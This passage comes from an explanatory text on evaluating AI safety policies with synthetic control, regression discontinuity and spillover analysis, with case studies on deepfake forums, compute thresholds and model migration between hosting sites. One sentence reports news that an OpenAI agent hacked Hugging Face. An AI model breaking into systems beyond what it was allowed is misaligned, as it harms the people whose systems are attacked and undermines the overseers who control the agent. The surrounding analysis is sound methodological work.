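The bracketed term estimates how much of the mixture's mismatch before the policy will carry over into the later period. Suppose the mixture had 2 fewer incidents a month than the treated developer before the policy, and among the donors each extra incident in that period went with half an extra incident later. The correction would then add 1 incident a month to the counterfactual. The main version, based on ridge regression, is equivalent to allowing some negative weights, so it can extrapolate beyond the donors' range.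 A small extrapolation may be reasonable, but going from 79 images an hour to 6,700 would mean relying on the model far outside the data it was fitted to.

*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that requires the mixture of donors to move in parallel with the treated unit but not to match its level. The method also weights the periods before the policy, favouring those that best predict the donors' later outcomes, and then runs difference-in-differences with both sets of weights.

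The choice of method can matter a great deal. Arkhangelsky and colleagues re-examined California's 1988 tobacco measure, Proposition 99, using 38 other states as donors. These are the estimated effects on cigarette sales over the following 12 years:

| Method | Packs per person a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
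| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

The third estimate is half the first, and only the second is more than two standard errors from zero. The earlier trends were clearly not parallel, which is a good reason to distrust the first estimate. Choosing between the other two is harder, though Arkhangelsky and colleagues argue that their method is often the more credible when the two differ.

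### Placebo tests and their smallest p-value

With one treated unit, the usual way to judge whether a gap could be due to chance is to pretend that each donor adopted the policy. The analyst builds a synthetic control for each donor from the other units and measures how badly it misses before and after the policy date. For each unit j,

r_j = (typical miss after the policy date) / (typical miss before it)

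where the typical miss is the square root of the average squared gap. Dividing by the earlier miss allows for units that no mixture fits well. The p-value is the share of all N units, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's:

p = (number of units with r_j ≥ r_1) / N

The count always includes the treated unit, so p cannot be below 1/N. With five comparable developers plus the treated one, N is 6 and the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. A release gate that eliminated every incident would have the same p-value as one whose result only just exceeded the placebo results. Reaching the 5% level requires 19 donors, as in the similar test for difference-in-differences.

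*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) points out that some of the best-known applications, including the German reunification study, also have too few units for a placebo test to reach a p-value of 5%. Leaving the treated unit out of the count would allow a p-value of zero, but with six units the test would give a false alarm one time in six.

Their test leaves out two units at a time, which gives many more reference estimates, on the order of N² for N units. For California's tobacco measure, with 39 states, it gives a p-value of 0.024, compared with 0.026 (1/39) for the ordinary test. In their simulations, it produced false alarms less often than the maximum rate the theory guarantees. With six developers, however, a test at the 5% level still guarantees only that false alarms happen no more than one time in six.

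The p-value is also hard to interpret. It is exact if every unit was equally likely to receive the policy, but that assumption can be hard even to state. In the case of West Germany's 1990 reunification, Abadie points out that it is unclear with whom France would have reunified instead. Lei and Sudijono let the probability of treatment differ between states and find that the California result could stop being significant once some states were about 1.4 times as likely to be treated as they would be under equal probabilities. They consider the result robust to moderate confounding. A factor of 1.4 seems small for AI developers, because a company that has just had a scandal may be several times as likely as its competitors to adopt a safety policy.

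The augmented method commonly uses a test based on the treated unit's own past, like the one for difference-in-differences. The smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of periods, so with two years of monthly data it would be 1/24, or about 0.04, however many donors there are.

*Small Samples and Short Panels* (Stewart, Hettinger and colleagues, 2026) tested both extensions on simulated data with no policy effect, modelled on American wages and teenagers' soda consumption. With one treated unit and six donors, synthetic difference-in-differences' 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 87% of the time, and the method needed about 25 donors to perform properly. The augmented method's intervals contained the true effect close to 95% of the time when there were at least 20 periods, even with few donors. With only six periods, they always included zero, so the method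 could never have found an effect.

For a study of one developer with five competitors and two years of monthly data, the augmented method therefore looks like the better choice. But the simulated noise followed a normal distribution, so the same 20 periods may not be enough when most months have zero or one incident.

### Deepfake forums after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) applies synthetic control to a law about AI harm. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images after a complaint. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and the president had already indicated he would sign it. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography,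 shut down, blaming the loss of a "critical service provider". The paper treats the House vote and the shutdown as a single shock that began on 28 April.

The weekly data cover three other sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote. Two sites are unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. The third is 4chan, an anonymous forum divided into boards. On each site, the treated units were the sections most devoted to deepfakes, and the donors were sections for other kinds of pornography. The outcomes were new posts and, where users have names, newly active contributors (people who had not posted in the previous two months).

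These donor pools largely avoid the problem with Grok. On Website A, for instance, the deepfake subforum had about 75,000 posts during the study, and the other subforums ranged from under 1,000 to about 236,000, so a mixture of them could plausibly match its level. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro dropped two contributor series on Website B because no mixture fitted them well.

| Section and outcome | Average weekly gap | Ratio of squared misses, after to before | Rank | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
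|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737.1 | 79.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: contributors | +111.2 | 25.8 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +102.7 | 68.0 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": contributors | +11.1 | 15.4 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17.0 | 6.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
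| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −64.8 | 27.1 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294.2 | 43.4 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

In five of the seven tests, the treated section departed from its synthetic control more than any placebo section did, and always upwards. Over the 23 weeks, the extra posts came to about 23% of all posts in Website A's deepfake subforum during the study, 15% on the 4chan board and 5% in Website B's "AI-generated" category. The p-values don't measure these differences in size, and Website B has the lowest ones mainly because it has the most sections.

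The p-value for the 4chan result could not have been lower than 0.100, because only ten boards remained after the researchers removed poorly matched ones. They call the result significant because it reached that minimum, which is too generous. If every board were equally likely to rank first, the requests board would do so one time in ten without any effect. Under the same rule, a p-value of 0.5 could count as significant in a study with one donor. A fairer reading is that the result was the strongest the data allowed but still not very strong.

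The placebo sections also show that a large ratio means little by itself. On Website B, 22 of them had a larger ratio than the 6.0 for "Fakes". A typical section there moved well away from its synthetic control after April despite having no connection to deepfakes, perhaps because weights chosen to fit 25 weeks had partly fitted noise.

The agreement between the sites is more convincing than any single p-value. If the ranks were independent, the chance of coming first for posts on all three sites would be well under one in a thousand, even allowing for the choice of three categories on Website B. But the ranks may not be independent, because the donors were mostly ordinary pornography, and anything that made AI images easier to produce in 2025 would have raised all the treated sections relative to them. The placebo tests show that the changes in the deepfake sections were unusual, but not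 that the law or the shutdown caused them.

### A gap that opened before the vote

On Website A, the deepfake subforum began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March 2025. The gap was obvious by mid-April, before the House voted and while MrDeepfakes was still online.

One possible explanation is that users who had followed the bill, which was before the Senate in February, changed where they posted in anticipation. Another is the UK's Online Safety Act, which requires websites to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The British regulator, Ofcom, announced an enforcement programme on 3 March, with risk assessments due by 16 March.

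Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro checked this by backdating, which means moving the start of the policy to a date before any effect could have begun and refitting the weights. Backdating doesn't by itself bias a synthetic control, because the method lets the effect vary from week to week, and weeks with no effect will show no gap. Abadie also recommends backdating as a test of the method. When he moved German reunification back to 1980, the synthetic West Germany still followed the real one until about 1990, and the two diverged only around the time of the actual reunification.

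For Website A they moved the start to 16 March, the British deadline:

| Website A, deepfakes | Start on 28 April | Start on 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks after the start | 23 | 29 |
| Average weekly gap, posts | 737.1 | 762.7 |
| Average weekly gap, contributors | 111.2 | 102.7 |
| Ratio of squared misses, posts | 79.1 | 634.9 |
| Ratio of squared misses, contributors | 25.8 | 201.7 |
| p-value, both outcomes | 0.037 | 0.037 |

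With the later start date, the pre-period fit included six weeks in which the subforum was already diverging, which made the fit look poor. Moving the start date earlier removed those weeks from the ratios' denominator. It also left only 19 weeks to match with about 30 donors, which made a close match by chance more likely. The eightfold rise in the ratios therefore does not mean that the effect was eight times as strong or as certain.

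The average gaps are more informative. If the gap in posts had opened only after the vote, adding the six weeks before the vote would have lowered the average from 737 to about 585. Instead, the average rose slightly, to 763. The comparison is rough because the weights also changed, but it suggests that the gap was about as large in those six weeks as after the vote.

From the spring of 2025 until September, Website A's deepfake subforum grew far more than expected from its other subforums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept that backdating cannot separate anticipation of the American law from the British deadline. They still call the main effect robust because it persists whichever date they use. The growth is robust, but it cannot be confidently attributed to the vote and the shutdown, because most of it may have been under way before either. MrDeepfakes' closure on 5 May cannot explain a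 gap that was already obvious by mid-April.

The British law is also problematic as an explanation because it applied to whole websites, so it could have affected the donor subforums too. If it discouraged posting there, the synthetic control would be too low and the rise in deepfakes would look too large.

### An outage, changing tags and two shocks at once

4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. Posting on the requests board and in its synthetic control returned to the earlier trend only around 19 May, so both were still recovering in the first weeks after the vote. The requests board had fewer posts than its synthetic control before the outage, but quickly overtook it afterwards. That could be an effect of the vote and the shutdown, but the board may also have recovered faster than the others, or gained users who had changed their habits while the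 site was down. No weighting of the other boards can distinguish between these explanations, because the outage hit all of them just before the vote.

The requests board seems to be a good place to look for deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and classified 86.1% as requests for synthetic sexual images of real people. But deepfake users move between boards. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a deepfake community on another 4chan board that produced about 12,000 posts a week between June and November 2025 and then moved elsewhere on the site. If a little over a quarter of a community that size had moved to the requests board in the spring, its posts would have produced the whole estimated gap. There is no evidence that this happened, but researchers could not tell such a move from new activity by counting posts on a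 single board.

Tags cause a similar difficulty on Website B, where users label their own posts. After the vote, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose above their synthetic control, "Fakes" hardly changed, and "Celebrities" fell below theirs, though not significantly. People may have posted more deepfakes, or they may have become wary of labels that drew attention to real victims. Adding up the gaps wouldn't settle this, because one post can carry several tags. The "AI-generated" tag also covers any pornography made with AI, including pictures of people who do not exist, which the law did not target. Posts also did not rise immediately after the vote, but dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed sharply for a month.

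The compound treatment limits the conclusion even if every measurement is right. The law should discourage posting, whereas the loss of MrDeepfakes could send its users to other sites. A law that prevented 300 posts a week on Website A and a shutdown that added 1,037 would together produce the same gap of 737. The study therefore cannot show that the law failed to deter anyone. However, MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, so migration from it could account for the gap only if it came with much more posting. Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, also changed its content policy in the same fortnight, on 23 April, which may have affected posting too.

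Much of the law had also not begun to apply. The data end in September 2025, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up the required removal process, as The Star notes. The study can therefore measure the effect of the threat of prosecution and the expectation of enforcement, but not the effect of removing images. On the threat of prosecution, Medeiros and colleagues offer some support from a different kind of evidence, since many members of the communities they studied knew about the laws and seemed unconcerned.

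Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown redistributed activity instead of suppressing it. The data support the claim that activity did not visibly decline on these three sites, but they are weaker evidence that the two events caused the increases. The study also did not track individual users across sites.

The outcome is posting activity, not recorded incidents. The researchers counted posts directly, so the results do not depend on whether a victim complained or a journalist wrote a story. But posts vary in how much harm they represent. A post on Website B can contain a few images or thousands, and a post on 4chan can be a request that nobody fulfils. A study based on incident reports would have had far less data. Abraham and colleagues' record for roughly the same months contains about 13 deepfake incidents a month worldwide, while the estimated gap on one 4chan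 board was more than 3,000 posts a week.

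## Regression discontinuity at thresholds and dates

The forum study had to build its comparison group from sections of each site that had little to do with deepfakes. Regression discontinuity can be used when a rule has a cutoff in some quantity, such as training compute, called the running variable. It uses the cases just outside the cutoff as the comparison group for those just inside. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a jump in incidents at the cutoff is the rule's effect there.

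*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) describes a well-known study of Head Start, a US social programme. In 1965 the federal government helped the country's 300 poorest counties apply for Head Start money. Ludwig and Miller later compared child mortality in counties on either side of the cutoff, a poverty rate of 59.1984%. The poverty rates dated from 1960, so no county could have adjusted its rate to qualify. AI developers, by contrast, usually know a legal threshold before they train a model.

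### Estimating the jump

Write X for the running variable and c for the cutoff, and suppose the rule applies when X is at least c. The effect at the cutoff is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c] = (limit of E[Y | X = x] as x falls to c) − (limit of E[Y | X = x] as x rises to c)

The second equality requires continuity, which means average incidents with the rule and average incidents without it both change smoothly as X passes c. Incidents may depend heavily on X, but nothing except the rule may make them jump at c. Unlike parallel trends, this assumption does not involve the period before the policy.

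The standard estimator fits a straight line on each side of the cutoff, using only units within a distance h, the bandwidth. On each side, the analyst chooses a and b to

minimise Σ K((X_i − c)/h)·(Y_i − a − b·(X_i − c))²

The weight K is usually triangular, K(u) = 1 − |u|, so the units closest to the cutoff get the most weight. The intercept a is the height of the line at the cutoff, and the estimated effect is the intercept of the line fitted above the cutoff minus the intercept of the line fitted below it.

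Suppose a chatbot restricts some conversations for users under 18. Here the rule applies below the cutoff, so the sign is reversed.

| Months from 18th birthday (invented) | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million conversations | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The line for younger users reaches 4 incidents per million conversations at the birthday, and the line for older users starts at 5. The restriction therefore prevents one incident per million conversations, a reduction of a fifth. Comparing the averages of the two groups would give a difference of 2.2, because it would also include the general rise in incidents with age.

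A wide bandwidth uses more data but can make a curve look like a jump. Software usually picks the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error, but some bias from curvature remains. Cattaneo and Titiunik calculate that an ordinary 95% confidence interval at that bandwidth might contain the true effect only about 80% of the time. They recommend an interval that corrects for the bias and is wider to allow for error in the correction.

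A regression discontinuity estimates the effect only near the cutoff. The estimate of one incident per million conversations applies to people about to turn 18, and the effect on 13-year-olds could be much larger or smaller. Extending the result to them requires further assumptions.

### The eighteenth birthday

Age is the most promising of the AI cutoffs because a popular chatbot could have thousands of users within a few weeks of their 18th birthday. But many people also leave school or move away from home at about 18, which could change both how they use a chatbot and how vulnerable they are. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) raises the same problem for studies of the US drinking age: if mortality jumps at 21 for some other reason, the jump can't be attributed to drinking.

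If incidents already jumped by 0.4 per million conversations at 18 in the year before the restriction, the analyst can subtract that from the later jump of 1, leaving an effect of 0.6. This combines regression discontinuity with difference-in-differences, and it assumes that the other causes of the jump stayed the same.

A user who turned 18 last week had the restriction until last week. If harm builds up over months of conversation, users just under and just over 18 will look similar even if the restriction does a lot of good over several years.

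Age in days is also missing from most public incident records. Mengesha and colleagues expect that a search for teenage suicides assisted by language models would find few full matches, and this design needs many cases within months of one birthday. Reporting may also jump at 18. If journalists are more likely to cover harm to a child than harm to a young adult, a larger share of incidents will be recorded on the restricted side, and the restriction will look less effective than it is. The company's own logs would avoid both problems if it knows its users' ages.

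Nobody can choose their date of birth, but they can type in a false one. If the chatbot relies on stated age, the users who appear to be just over 18 may include many 15-year-olds. An analyst with verified ages could use those instead and treat the cutoff as "fuzzy", meaning that crossing it changes the probability of being restricted by less than 100 percentage points. The estimator is then

effect = (jump in incidents) / (jump in the share of users restricted)

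If the restriction covers 70% of users just under 18 and 5% of those just over, a jump of 0.65 incidents per million conversations implies an effect of 0.65/(0.70 − 0.05) = 1 incident per million conversations. Under further assumptions, this is the effect on users whose access changes at 18.

A chatbot could also estimate a user's age from their behaviour and apply the restriction based on that estimate, which would then be the running variable. Users might try to seem older, but they would find it hard to get an estimate just above the cutoff on purpose.

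### Looking for units that chose their side

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, distinguishes partial from complete control over the running variable. Complete control usually undermines the design, while partial control, where chance still affects which side of the cutoff a unit lands on, usually does not. McCrary's example is a US employment discrimination law that covers firms with 15 or more employees. An owner who wants to discriminate, and would otherwise employ 15 or 16 people, can stop at 14. Firms just below the cutoff would then differ from those just above it even if the law had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

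If many units do this, there will be too many just on one side of the cutoff and too few on the other. McCrary's test looks for that gap. It draws a fine histogram of the running variable, smooths it separately on each side, and compares the two heights at the cutoff, f₊ above and f₋ below:

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

With n units and bandwidth h, the standard error is approximately

√[(24/5) · (1/(n·h)) · (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)]

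McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives, where voters can hardly coordinate to produce a narrow win, and found no significant jump at 50%. He also applied it to votes on bills within the House, where members can make deals and check that others keep them, and found strong evidence of manipulation around the passing mark.

The test can miss manipulation in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers who alter marks so that pupils who would benefit from summer school have to attend and those it would harm do not. If teachers move equal numbers of pupils across the cutoff in each direction, the histogram stays smooth but the estimated benefit of summer school is wrong.

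A manipulation test with little data will also rarely detect manipulation. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 manipulation tests as equivalence tests, like those for pre-trends, using data from 36 published regression discontinuity studies. In over 44% of them, he could not rule out a 50% upward jump in density at the cutoff.

### Compute thresholds in Europe and the United States

The EU's cutoff is 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual calculations used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this level has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk category (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The Commission can also place a model below the cutoff in that category, so the cutoff is fuzzy.

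California's SB 53 uses a higher compute cutoff and adds a revenue test. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier-AI laws, it covers models above 10^26 operations whose developers had gross revenue of at least $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's final RAISE Act uses the same criteria. Once both laws are in force, a jump at that cutoff would be their combined effect.

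Very few models are available for either comparison. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a total of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. The totals differ partly because developers often keep training compute private, so outsiders have to estimate it. An estimate wrong by a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, which makes any jump in incident rates harder to detect.

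If the fifteen models were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, only four or five would be within a factor of two above the EU cutoff. Suppose an analyst had five evenly spaced models on each side, and incident rates typically varied by a factor of two between similar models. The standard error of the jump in the log rate would be about 0.89. The law would have to reduce incidents by about 92% for the analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect.

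That calculation requires each model's incident rate. News reports often name a product, such as ChatGPT, which may run on several models, and companies rarely publish usage for each model. Only the authorities that receive incident reports under these laws could ask for the model's name.

The revenue test has even fewer units. OpenAI and xAI developed the three models above 10^26, and according to CSIS both expect revenue in the billions, far above the $500 million threshold. A company that trained such a model with revenue of $490 million would be a natural comparison for one with $510 million, but there may be no such pair. Companies control revenue less precisely than compute, though one close to the threshold might be able to delay a contract until January.

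Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to cross the EU cutoff in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the cutoff by the end of 2028. But as training runs grow, many of these will be too far above 10^25 to be useful for a comparison at the cutoff. Even with 100 models close to the cutoff on each side, the smallest detectable reduction would be about 42%.

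The result would also be local, applying only to models near the threshold of 10^25 operations, while much of the concern about catastrophic harm is about models trained with far more compute.

### Do developers stay below the line?

Developers plan their training runs, so they have almost complete control over how much compute they use. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, argue that developers could keep a model below a threshold without making it less capable. If the developers most reluctant to do safety tests were the ones that stopped just short of the threshold, incidents might be more common just below it even if the law did nothing, and the law would appear to work.

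That is an argument about what developers could do. No published study appears to measure whether they do bunch below compute thresholds, and current data would be too sparse for one.

In McCrary's formula, the product n·h·f is roughly the number of units within one bandwidth on each side of the cutoff, so with five models on each side the standard error of θ is about √(4.8 × 2/5) = 1.39. The estimated density below the cutoff would have to be about 15 times the density above it for the difference to be statistically significant. Detecting a density twice as high below the cutoff would take roughly 350 models within the bandwidth. The formula is an approximation for large samples, and the smallest dataset in McCrary's simulations had 1,000 observations.

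*Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) proposes a simpler test that suits small samples better. If the density is continuous, about half of the units closest to the cutoff should fall on each side, as with coin tosses. With the five closest models, even a 5–0 split has a two-sided p-value of 0.06. With the ten closest, at least nine would have to be on the same side to reject continuity at the 5% level. If bunching made a model twice as likely to be just below the line as just above it, the test would detect this only about 10% of the time.

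Widening the window to include more models creates a different error. Even without any law, there would be fewer models at the top of the range, because the largest training runs are expensive and recent. Finding around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26 is therefore not strong evidence that developers avoid the American cutoff, even though coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

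### The date as the running variable

Some researchers treat the calendar date as the running variable and the policy's start date as the cutoff. The estimator is the same, with X as the day or hour and Y as the number or share of incidents. Hausman and Rapson reviewed this practice in 2018 and concluded that it is closer to an event study than to a true regression discontinuity. Cattaneo and Titiunik also find it generally hard to reconcile with the traditional design.

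In the age example, many people are close to the cutoff, and chance largely decides who was born a few weeks earlier. When the cutoff is a date, there is often only one developer, observed once a day. A density test then can't detect manipulation, because each day has exactly one observation. The developer can still manipulate the comparison by choosing the start date in response to recent incidents or by changing its behaviour before that date.

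Adding data also causes more problems when the cutoff is a date instead of an age. A larger sample of users includes more people close to their eighteenth birthdays, which lets the analyst narrow the bandwidth, but a longer record of one developer adds only days further from the policy, when the developer may have had different models, users and press coverage. Once the window is wide enough for trends to matter, the analyst must assume, as in an interrupted time series, that the earlier trend would have continued without the policy.

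Serial correlation also reduces the information each extra day adds. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and shrinks by the same factor with each further day, 30 days give about as much information about an average as ten independent days. At a correlation of 0.8, they give about as much as three. Splitting the days into hours helps less than the larger number of observations suggests, because neighboring hours are correlated too.

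Other events can fall close to the policy date. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days earlier, news had broken that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A jump in recorded incidents that August could therefore reflect the disclosures that followed the hack. A grace period also ended on 2 August, so a company might have complied months earlier.

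### From hourly data to monthly counts

The method works best when a platform changes something for everyone at a known moment and records the outcome many times an hour. X's limits on Grok could have been such a case. During the surge in January 2026, Grok's account posted about 20,000 images an hour. Even at a tenth of that volume, a random sample of 2,000 images from one hour would give the share that were sexualised to within about two percentage points. If that share had fallen from half to a tenth between one hour and the next, just as X switched on a block, few other explanations would be plausible. The analyst would still need to check that the share did not usually drop at that time of day.

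The public record is much less precise than this. A standard check, known as a donut hole, is to leave out observations around the cutoff. Because X introduced its limits in stages, the hole would be eight days wide, and the fitted lines on either side would have to extend across a week in which other things were changing too.

Even perfect hourly data would measure only the immediate effect. Users may take days to find a new wording that gets past a block, or to move to another tool. To include those responses, the analyst has to extend the window, but then slower changes could again explain the result.

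Monthly incident counts are too coarse for regression discontinuity. Suppose a developer averages 10 incidents a month, with only chance variation. With 12 months of data on each side of the cutoff, the estimated jump has a standard error of about 2.6 incidents a month, so the policy would have to prevent about seven of the ten to have an 80% chance of being detected. A year is also too wide a window for a method that relies on data near the cutoff. Using only three months on each side roughly doubles the standard error to 5.4, and then even a policy that prevented every incident would usually go undetected. The AI Incident Database's self-driving series averages 0.62 incidents a month, and its standard error with a year on each side is about 0.7, which is more than the average.

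A policy that phases in may not produce a jump. Suppose a release gate prevents 2% of incidents in its first month, 4% in its second and so on, up to 24% after a year. The jump on the start date is then close to zero, and a regression discontinuity estimate of zero would be correct. A variant called the regression kink design estimates a change in slope instead, but with a single monthly series it amounts to an interrupted time series analysis.

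## Spillovers to other developers, and comparisons inside one developer

Every method that uses a comparison group assumes the policy does not affect that group. AI companies share many of their users and copy one another's safety measures, so this assumption may often fail.

### When the policy also changes the comparison group

Suppose that without the policy, incidents would have changed by the same amount c at the treated developer and at its rivals. The policy changes incidents at the treated developer by the ATT and at the average rival by s, the spillover. The observed changes are then c + ATT at the treated developer and c + s at the rivals, and difference-in-differences gives

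estimate = (c + ATT) − (c + s) = ATT − s

Differencing removes the change common to both groups but leaves the spillover in the estimate. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) proves a general version of this.

In the invented example below, developer A and one rival each have 10 incidents a month and would have stayed at that level if A had not adopted a safety rule. The rule prevents 4 of A's own incidents.

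| What happens at the rival (invented) | A's incidents | Rival's incidents | Estimated effect | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| Three of A's four incidents happen there instead | 6 | 13 | −7 | −1 |
| All four happen there instead | 6 | 14 | −8 | 0 |
| It copies the rule and prevents three of its own | 6 | 7 | −1 | −7 |
| It copies the rule and prevents four of its own | 6 | 6 | 0 | −8 |

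If people who misuse A's product move to the rival, the estimated effect is twice the actual drop in A's incidents, even though the rule prevented none overall. The estimate is zero if the rival copies the rule and it works equally well there, although the rule prevented eight incidents a month.

Comparing A with more rivals can reduce the bias from displacement. If three incidents a month spread evenly over ten rivals, the average rival gains only 0.3 and the estimate is −4.3, close to the true effect on A. But total incidents still fall by only one a month, so even an accurate estimate of the effect on A can be a poor guide to the effect on the public. Adding rivals does not reduce the bias from imitation if they all copy the rule.

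The effect on total harm is the ATT plus the spillovers at every other developer. To measure it, an analyst would have to add up incidents at all the developers that might receive A's users or copy its rule. That leaves no comparison group, so the analysis becomes a before-and-after study of the industry. The count would also miss some displaced harm, for example if people switched to models that run on their own computers.

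Displacement also depends on how many developers have the policy. A user whom A turns away can try a rival, but would have fewer places to go if a law covered both companies. A's rule alone could therefore have a much smaller effect on total harm than A's share of the law's effect.

### Choosing rivals the policy cannot reach

One remedy is to drop the comparison units that the policy probably affected. Butts shows that this removes the bias if the remaining units are unaffected and would have followed the same trend as the treated ones. But dropping units leaves less data, and the units furthest from the policy may be the least similar to the treated ones.

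Butts illustrates the problem using US Empowerment Zones, poor neighbourhoods where the federal government gave businesses incentives to set up. Researchers who compared the Zones with areas whose applications had failed, typically far away, found that poverty fell significantly. Others compared the Zones with areas within 1,000 feet of them and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the Zones also reduced poverty nearby.

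A chatbot's closest competitor has similar users, abilities and press coverage, so the two products' incidents are more likely to follow parallel trends. But users blocked by the chatbot are also most likely to move to that competitor. A maker of self-driving cars would receive none of those users, but its incidents would be little help in estimating how the chatbot's would have changed without the policy.

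Synthetic control can make the problem worse because it may give most of the weight to a few similar donors. If three displaced incidents all went to one of ten rivals, the plain average would rise by 0.3, but a synthetic control that gave that rival a weight of 0.8 would rise by 2.4. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that the method may select donors affected by spillovers if the spillovers travel through the same channels that made the units' outcomes move together.

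### From Civitai to Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. It cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord.

That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The copies had generic names such as "Test model", but visitors to a separate website could look up what each one was. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so roughly a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face.

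Suppose an analyst used Hugging Face as the comparison group and nothing else changed. Civitai's count fell by 50,000 and Hugging Face's rose by 5,000, so difference-in-differences would give a reduction of 55,000. The actual fall across the two sites would be 45,000.

The saved copies are a tenth of the models, but they may account for a different share of the harm. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, the copies could account for much more than a tenth of the images people made. The figure also leaves out copies kept elsewhere. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) points out that banned models can survive on users' own machines and in private channels. The paper also gives the figure of about 5,000, but it takes that figure from press reports, so it is not independent confirmation.

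Two later studies give other percentages that are easy to mistake for displacement rates. *Monet* (2026) identified 8,318 models tailored to harmful uses on CivArchive, a site that indexes models from many hosts, and found that 997 (12%) were no longer available on Civitai, their original host. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI undressing tools on 4chan, found that 63% of the models users shared through one archive had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. Neither figure is a displacement rate, because both are shares of the archived models rather than of the deleted ones, most of which may never have reached an archive.

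*Monet* shows that a small number of people can undermine a ban. It traced 3,820 archived files to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them.

Displacement can also happen inside one company. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app still produced explicit images after X introduced its limits, so blocked users could switch to them, though it is unclear how many did. If an analyst used the app as a comparison group for X, any switching would make the limits look more effective than they were.

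### Six companies with the same deadline

Imitation may be the bigger obstacle for studies of frontier developers. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If all six comply, none can serve as an untreated comparison for the others. Comparing any two would show no effect even if auditors cut incidents by a fifth at every company.

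Companies outside the agreement could still serve as a comparison group, but many are smaller or foreign, and their incidents may follow different trends. An analyst could instead compare companies that hired auditors early with those that waited until the deadline, but this may leave only a few weeks of data. Using a company that already had an outside auditor as the comparison would be a "forbidden" comparison unless the auditor's effect had stopped changing.

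The auditors are also only one part of a package. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that all six companies signed a voluntary accord in September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. They may have started to change their behaviour then. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A fall in incidents in early 2027 could come from any of these measures.

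Laws may have similar spillovers. A developer that sells the same model everywhere might find it easiest to apply California's rules in every state. A comparison of California with Texas would then show little or no effect, even if the law had prevented many incidents in both states.

### Comparing regions within one developer

An analyst can compare different parts of the same developer instead of comparing it with rival companies. If a safety feature reaches some countries before others, the countries that don't have it yet can serve as the comparison group.

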